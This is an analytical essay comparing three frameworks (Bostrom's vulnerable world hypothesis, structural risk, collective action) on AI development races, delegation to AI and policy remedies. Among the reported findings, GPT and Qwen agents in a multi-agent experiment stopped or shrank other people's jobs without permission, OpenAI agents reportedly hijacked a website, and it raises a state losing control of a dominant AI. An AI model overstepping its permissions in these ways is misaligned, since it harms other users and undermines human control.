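In one of the four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had a queue of jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that could not cover them all. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 7 per cent without messages and 64 per cent for a coordinator using the same model. Separate agents also did worse than a coordinator at finding urgent appointments in a full clinic, arranging group meals and trips, and merging software changes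 before a deadline, though the gap for software changes was much smaller, at 81 against 92 per cent.

GPT and Qwen agents behaved like Hardin's herdsmen, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times a night, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Yet the group usually got better results on nights with such interference than on nights without it, so interference was not the main problem. Often the agents did too little. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. An agent that did nothing left its own user's jobs undone, so these agents were not free riding, although the decline resembles Olson's rule about large groups.

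In the group bookings, agents confirmed orders before reading their messages. One person in each group had made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request but had often not yet seen it. Paliskara and colleagues reran bookings that had gone wrong. When the software blocked agents from confirming until they had read all their messages, Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with about 46 per cent without the block.

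Other fixes were just as mild. In the computing game, adding an agent with no jobs improved the result at every team size, even when it could only give advice. At the clinic, a few standing instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84. Most of these failures look more like missed coordination than a prisoner's dilemma, in which advice should have done little good because each agent would still have gained by ignoring it.

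This evidence best supports the structural perspective. Paliskara and colleagues kept the model, the users and the budget the same and changed only who acted for whom, which is close to an experimental version of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. The Type-2b reading gets less support because there was no threshold, the damage was a bad night's work or a missed appointment, and a few lines of instructions often undid it.

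The experiment is better evidence about software than about society. Its largest teams had 52 agents, none of which could lose a customer, go to court or spend years working out rules with its neighbours, as the villagers in Ostrom's book did. The people in the scenarios had also already handed over the task, so the experiment can't show why firms delegate or whether they would stop after a bad result. Whoever designed these settings could add a lead agent or a rule about reading messages, but where agents from thousands of firms meet without a common owner, there may be no one responsible for making such changes.

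### Warheads, emissions and the ozone layer

Bostrom takes his evidence from how governments have behaved. He counts nuclear weapons and climate change as failures of cooperation and the Montreal Protocol as a success. Global governance was weak in all three cases, so something else must explain why cooperation succeeded in only one.

The nuclear record is mixed. After the war, most of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted to put nuclear energy under international control, but by then they had little say. The superpowers went on to build about 70,000 warheads by 1986. The world's stockpile has since fallen by about four fifths, which still leaves enough to devastate civilization. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

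States had more incentive to refrain from using nuclear weapons than to give them up. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could count on the other to strike back, so using the weapons meant suicide and restraint served each side's own interest. Giving them up would have left a state at the mercy of any rival that secretly kept some. Scholars disagree about how much the long peace owes to restraint. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also mentions scholars such as Kenneth Waltz who thought the danger was always very low.

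Governments in the climate talks did what the students did. In Copenhagen in 2009, they agreed that warming should stay below 2 degrees, then made voluntary pledges that Barrett and Dannenberg thought were virtually certain to miss the target. Scientists do not know where the dangerous threshold lies, so a government can tell itself that emitting a little more will not matter, and its country keeps all the money saved by not cutting further.

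Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so the treaty did not depend on fear of a threshold. Suppose that staying out saves a country 3 units but loses it 1 unit in trade for every ten countries that have joined. An outsider does better to stay out when the treaty has 20 members, since it loses only 2 units, but does better to join when there are 40, since it would otherwise lose 4. The treaty turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each remaining country had a selfish reason to join once enough others had. Barrett and Dannenberg mention a treaty on oil pollution from tankers that worked through a technical standard, which became more valuable to each country as others adopted it.

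The Montreal Protocol counts against the view that only something like a world government can solve such problems. Many countries were making money from CFCs, which harmed everyone, and they stopped without leaving the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom could answer that it was an easy case, because manufacturers were able to develop substitutes and no country's safety depended on having more CFCs than its neighbour.

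Where governments see AI as a source of military power, it lacks the second advantage, so restraining a race looks more like disarmament than like protecting the ozone layer. Delegation to AI by lenders and hospitals looks more like emissions, because many actors each save money by doing it and nobody can locate the threshold. Weak global governance was common to all three cases, so the economics of collective action explains the differences between them better than the vulnerable world hypothesis does. But three cases are very few, and a single future failure could bear out the hypothesis if it were bad enough.

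### What AI developers have said and done

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising to pause alone is still the most telling action by an AI developer. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the call, and that over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington, in an open letter, to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

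Anthropic's two moves are compatible. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do has no reason to promise to stop alone, but it has good reason to want a joint promise. This is true in both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, although in a prisoner's dilemma the company would sign the agreement and then speed up in secret. Executives could have made the same statements in September in either situation.

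According to Fudenberg and Koh, some critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. If so, support for pacing is not evidence of restraint.

Developers' public statements in support of a slowdown resemble the proposals that Barrett and Dannenberg's students made before they bought any chips. The groups that did not know the threshold proposed the most and bought the least. A company has more to lose by breaking its word than the students did, because it has to deal with the same rivals, employees and regulators the following year. Still, the result is a good reason to give these statements little weight until a developer does something that costs it money, such as holding back a finished model while a competitor releases one.

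Outsiders may not find out quickly what a developer has done. Paliskara and colleagues cite a September 2026 Reuters report of a previously undisclosed incident that spring, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other to a safe pace only if they notice fairly soon when one speeds up. If news of an incident involving a public website can take months to come out, a faster training schedule inside a company could stay hidden at least as long.

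Evidence about delegation comes more from what people do than from what they say, and in software it strongly suggests that people are handing work to AI. Paliskara and colleagues quote a February 2026 projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would write more than 20 per cent of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by the end of 2026. The projection covers programmers everywhere, not only those who build AI.

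*Worse Together* is itself an example of delegation in AI research. One of its three authors works at Anthropic, and the other two did the work in a fellowship programme that the company runs. They used language models to help create every scenario, to refine the instructions that repaired the teams, and to judge whether one agent had agreed to another's interference. Paliskara and colleagues say that they reviewed all the AI-assisted work, but they did not check the AI judges' verdicts on consent and fabricated claims against human judgments. These steps saved time and probably did little harm to the results, because the main scores came from the software's logs. The lender in the opening example also began with a sensible saving on work that people could still have done themselves.

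## Whether the three lenses recommend different policies

Slowing a race requires changing what developers gain by racing, what they know about one another, or who has power over them. Economists mostly work on gains and information, analysts of structural risk look to shared rules and institutions, and Bostrom concentrates on power. But people who explain a danger differently can still support the same policy. The fairest test of whether the lenses recommend different policies is to rank legal liability, outside audits, an international agreement and hardware monitoring under each one.

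### One list, ranked three ways

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, making human motives less varied, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing relations between states far more effectively. He rejects a general halt to invention, which he thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours holding back especially dangerous lines of research. Changing motives could help where only a few actors matter. For example, the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a Type-2b vulnerability, however, the motives of a large part of the world's population would have to change.

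Bostrom also thinks that one actor's caution may not help much with a Type-2a vulnerability and "would do basically nothing" with a Type-2b one. The remaining options are policing and global governance.

The global governance Bostrom has in mind would have to solve coordination problems between states whenever failure would mean devastation, even if some states had strong reasons to cheat or stay out. It would not have to make states cooperate on anything else. He includes the power to regulate development races, which would cover a race between AI developers. This governance need not be fully legitimate, because a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would, in theory, be sufficient.

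Bostrom proposes intensive surveillance mainly for Type-1 vulnerabilities, where one undeterred person could destroy a city. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Type-2b vulnerabilities don't require such surveillance unless the harmful acts are very hard to observe. For example, emissions build up slowly, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

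Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky choices, coordinated changes in behaviour are often the most effective remedy and sometimes the only one. Within a country, they look to regulation and legal liability, which are also economists' tools. They think the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. They would also bring in more social scientists and historians, who study how wars and segregation can happen without anyone necessarily wanting them.

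Economists don't generally favour any one of the four policies, because the best choice depends on the payoffs. Tan treats liability and prize-sharing as complementary, since liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive and prize-sharing reduces the loss from coming second.

| Policy | Vulnerable world hypothesis | Structural risk | Collective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Can work for small harms that build up, but comes too late for a single devastating one | Useful within countries, which have courts to enforce it | Strong if developers pay before the harm |
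| Outside audits | Useful mainly if someone can act on them | Strong if the auditors are competent | Strong if rivals would hold back once sure of one another |
| International agreement | Top priority, provided someone can enforce it | Top priority, along with shared norms | Depends on whether it gives each country a reason to join and comply |
| Hardware monitoring | Strong for racing, of little use for delegation | A way to detect violations | Helps if it confirms restraint, but may do harm if it shows only who is ahead |

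These rankings differ, but nobody has to reject a policy that the others support. The main disagreement is about enforcement. Someone who accepts the hypothesis wants an agreement that holds even when a state would gain a lot by breaking it. An economist would first try to reduce that gain, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty, and would turn to compulsion if that failed.

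The lenses conflict over the value of acting alone. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both by itself and through cooperation. Acting alone may achieve little on Bostrom's account, but it could achieve a lot in the coordination game from the opening section. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer will test in full, so it cuts its own tests. If the developer then opens its test records and the rival's estimate rises to 60 per cent, the rival does better to test too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same openness would not change the rival's best choice.

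### Should developers disclose unreleased models?

Fudenberg and Koh give the clearest economic reason for requiring developers to report what their best internal models can do before releasing them. In their model, a firm can build a lead in secret and keep the advantage after its rival finds out. But the model also implies that disclosure often makes no difference.

With the lower values of α and β used earlier, disclosure can matter only when the hazard is between 2 and 5 per cent a year. If internal progress stays hidden for a year, pacing fails when the hazard is between 2 and about 2.2 per cent, and prompt disclosure would make pacing possible again. If a lead is worth more, with α at 0.30 and β at 0.26, this range extends to about 3.1 per cent.

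Revealing progress would not change whether firms could sustain pacing if the hazard lay outside the band. A government that relied on disclosure alone would be betting that the hazard lay inside the band.

Firms within the band would benefit from committing to reveal their progress, so they might let evaluators in even without a law. Each would still want proof that its rival had done the same, and a legal duty could provide that. But disclosure could also make teams more reckless or set off a sprint at the end of the race. Tan suggests sharing the prize to make such a sprint less likely.

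An analyst of structural risk would also want disclosure rules to require reports on shortened tests, overruled objections and release deadlines, as well as capabilities. In the Uber case, a report on what the car could detect would have been reassuring but would have missed the danger, which came from the decision to switch off the emergency brake. A similar report on an AI model might describe its abilities accurately but omit that managers had cut testing from ten weeks to two.

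Someone also has to understand the reports. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could read the same results and each conclude that the other was ahead. This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's call for more competent regulators.

The vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to keep some of this information from the public. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb. He could ask his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, but they might ignore him. If he explained, he would spread the secret. A report that an unreleased model can design a dangerous pathogen presents the same problem, because other people would learn from it that the task is possible and perhaps how to attempt it.

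The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each person who sees a report has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent with ten readers and 87 per cent with a hundred. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" for surveillance systems, and it could help here too. Several independent parties would have to give permission before anyone saw the data, and each would see only what it needed. An evaluator could then confirm that a developer was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how its model worked.

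All three approaches can therefore support confidential disclosure to a competent outsider. Economists want disclosure so that rivals can respond to one another, structural analysts so that institutions can see the pressures on developers, and those who accept the hypothesis so that someone can step in. They disagree about who should receive the information. Economists want rivals to learn quickly when a developer suddenly speeds up, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe want more kinds of experts involved, while Bostrom's argument favours few readers. They also disagree about what should happen when a report reveals a serious danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival's response is the penalty. Under the hypothesis, a report is of little use unless someone has the power to stop the developer.

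### Should there be limits on delegation?

An economist would support a limit on delegation only if delegation did some harm that firms ignored, such as eroding a competence that everyone relies on. Otherwise, the limit would just raise prices.

In the earlier example of 100 lenders, each gains 1 unit by delegating, and each loses 20 if too many do. Suppose they know only that the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 40 to 79. Once 39 have delegated, one more adds a 1-in-40 chance of disaster, which is an expected loss of 0.5 units for each lender. The next lender still delegates, because it gains 1 unit. But the expected loss across all 100 lenders is 50 units, so a regulator acting for the group would stop at 39.

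The 61 lenders that had to hold back might resent this. The regulator could charge each of the 39 that delegated a fee of 0.61 units and divide the money among the 61, so that each of the 100 lenders gained 0.39 units. A fee without a limit on how many lenders could delegate would be riskier, because if the regulator set it slightly too low, many more might delegate than it intended. Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity is generally better than a price when damage rises steeply beyond some point.

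A structural analyst would doubt that the limit would last. As AI improved, lenders would gain more from delegating, and so from lobbying against the rule. Business might move to countries without such a rule, as it does in Critch's story of the Production Web. If people expected the law to change, few might train as loan officers even while it protected the job. The regulator might also use AI to check compliance, and so lose its own ability to judge a loan. A structural analyst would therefore favour rules shared by several countries, and some way to keep up the supply of trained people.

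The hypothesis draws attention to how easily a regulator could observe delegation. A formal decision to let AI approve loans is easy to find in a lender's records, but it is much harder to tell whether a loan officer who signs every AI recommendation has thought about any of them. To enforce independent judgement, a regulator might have to record how long officers looked at each file and what they read, which would be a small workplace version of the Panopticon.

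A less intrusive option would be for the regulator to have each lender switch off its AI for one week a year and see whether its staff could still judge loans. That would measure the ability that the threshold depends on without monitoring individual decisions. It would not matter much if a few lenders cheated, as long as enough of them kept the skill.

Bostrom's case for preventive policing gives little support to stronger measures against delegating decisions to AI. He defends the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, such as preparing to destroy a city, whereas letting a computer approve a loan is legal and most customers may like the result. His case for global governance applies only if delegation could devastate civilization and some states refused to regulate it.

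Nuclear weapons call for a stricter rule, since one bad decision could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might lead states to delegate launch decisions to AI. Several governments have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and a weaker state that was falling behind might find automation attractive. All three lenses support a ban on delegating launch decisions to AI. The structural lens also implies that protecting a state's ability to retaliate might do as much as the ban to keep people in charge, because a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a motive to automate.

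AI research falls between lending and nuclear weapons. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, companies already use AI to develop new models. OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. These developers are delegating too, but they are few and each could do great harm, so their case resembles Type-2a more than the lenders' does. A regulator could also inspect a handful of companies far more easily than thousands of lenders, hospitals and ministries.

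The recommendations conflict most clearly when the expected harm is moderate. Suppose delegating to AI would leave people comfortable but with much less say over their institutions. An analyst of structural risk could support limiting delegation to preserve people's influence, and so could an economist, if people would pay to keep that influence. The ordinary version of Bostrom's hypothesis gives no reason for a limit, because this outcome falls short of his threshold for devastation.

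### When the remedy is a danger

Bostrom lists many of the dangers of his own remedies. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs unable to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology or special interest captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative. He warns that even an unused surveillance system could create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might switch it on.

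The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad, and that voters would know even less about its work than about the work of their national governments. These are strong objections to a government with general powers. They apply less to a body that could only inspect AI developers, although such a body might try to expand its role.

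Control over AI can also concentrate without a world government. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. The episode shows how much one government can decide for other countries when it has authority over a leading developer. Countries that depend on that developer may respond by trying to build their own models, which would add competitors to the race.

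A dominant superpower is the most dangerous version of the remedy. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy. In theory, that would meet Bostrom's condition. But if the state lost control of its AI, the AI could end up at the top of the hierarchy instead.

The prospect of such dominance could also make the race worse. In the winner-takes-all example of Tan's model, countries deploy when the prize is worth more than 12.5, so they wait if it is worth 10. If they come to believe that the winner will also set the rules for the world, and this raises the prize's value to 20, both want to deploy first. Relying on one state to end the semi-anarchic condition could therefore create the Type-2a vulnerability that its power was supposed to prevent.

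In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objects to how Bostrom weighs the evidence. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in imagined futures should look just as hard for new dangers. He also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" and worries that policymakers handle extreme scenarios especially badly, giving their response to fears about nanotechnology as an example.

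This warning applies to AI, since a law written for runaway superintelligence might impose the same controls on a lender's software, where they would do little good. Hanson also doubts that technology is steadily making individuals more destructive, and says he has never seen data that show it. This doubt challenges the Type-1 argument but not the argument about racing, which involves powerful companies and states. He does not oppose governance as such, and thinks the best lesson may be to make governments better at their work, so that people can have the benefits with fewer of the drawbacks.

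The philosopher Michael Huemer is a libertarian, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) he reluctantly argues for tyranny. As technology advances, it lets people do more with fewer resources, and they can nearly always use that power to do harm. He concludes that one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and that among 8 billion people somebody will want to. If 100 trillion people might otherwise live in the future, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

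Huemer considers tight control of a few dangerous technologies, but fears that nobody could anticipate them all. He also considers better defences, but thinks destruction is usually easier. The remaining option is to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. He then asks his readers for a better alternative. One proposed making the producers and sellers of dangerous technology liable for its misuse, so that they would screen their customers. This relies on economic incentives, whereas Huemer had treated the danger as a matter for the police. Another reader pointed out that states have been the most effective means for a small group to destroy whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this did not solve the problem of dangerous individuals.

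In *Mike Huemer on the Case for Tyranny*, a discussion of Huemer's post, a commenter objected that total monitoring would create a single point of failure with no accountability. Even if Huemer can answer that objection, his argument does not apply to racing or delegation, because it depends on someone wanting to destroy the world, and the developer and the lender want to stay in business. They respond to fines, audits and lost customers, so there is much less need to stop them before they act.

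Bostrom replies to all such objections that he has given one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and has not decided whether they would be desirable overall. He says this reason's weight is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He also suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project from being started in a crisis. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one reader defends him on similar grounds, arguing that critics often mistake a claim about an extreme biological weapon for a general demand for mass surveillance.

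The reply is fair, but his argument still depends on figures that nobody has. Suppose a powerful global institution would lower the chance of devastation by five percentage points if the hypothesis is true and leave it unchanged if the hypothesis is false, but would raise the chance of an equally bad permanent tyranny by one point in either case. The institution would be worth creating only if the hypothesis had more than a 20 per cent chance of being true. Now suppose that audits, liability and a narrow treaty could remove four of those five points by themselves. The institution would then remove only one more point, so it would break even only if the hypothesis were certain to be true. The case for a drastic remedy therefore depends on how well the milder ones work as well as on whether the world is vulnerable.

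### The proposals of November 2026

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

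Burnham and Bostrom both think that a certain level of technology would be very dangerous without better governance, but Burnham was speaking only about AI. He told a parliamentary committee that it was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. He also had evidence specific to AI. The day before, the AI Security Institute had written to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend, as Faisal reports. Someone with no opinion about other inventions could therefore accept his argument.

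Burnham's remedies depend even less on the hypothesis. Incident reports and independent checks give competitors and regulators better information, which economists recommend when actors would hold back if they could trust one another. These measures would also help against harms far below Bostrom's threshold. For example, Burnham told the committee of signs that AI had helped whoever carried out the previous week's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

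The principle of human control limits delegation, and the hard part will be deciding what it requires. A legal right to overrule AI would not be enough. If the compact also required proof that people could still do the delegated work, it would address the danger that the structural account describes.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This is closest to the structural approach, since it would create a shared institution before deciding on most of the rules. How close it came to Bostrom's idea of global governance would depend on whether the overseers could compel states to comply or only publish their findings.

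Six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could help the signers trust one another in a coordination game. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, because countries and companies lose nothing by breaking the promise or not signing.

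All three proposals can be justified without the vulnerable world hypothesis, and someone who accepted the hypothesis would probably consider them too weak. A proposal that relied on it would ask states to give an institution power over dangers in biology or physics as well as AI, before those dangers had appeared or been identified.
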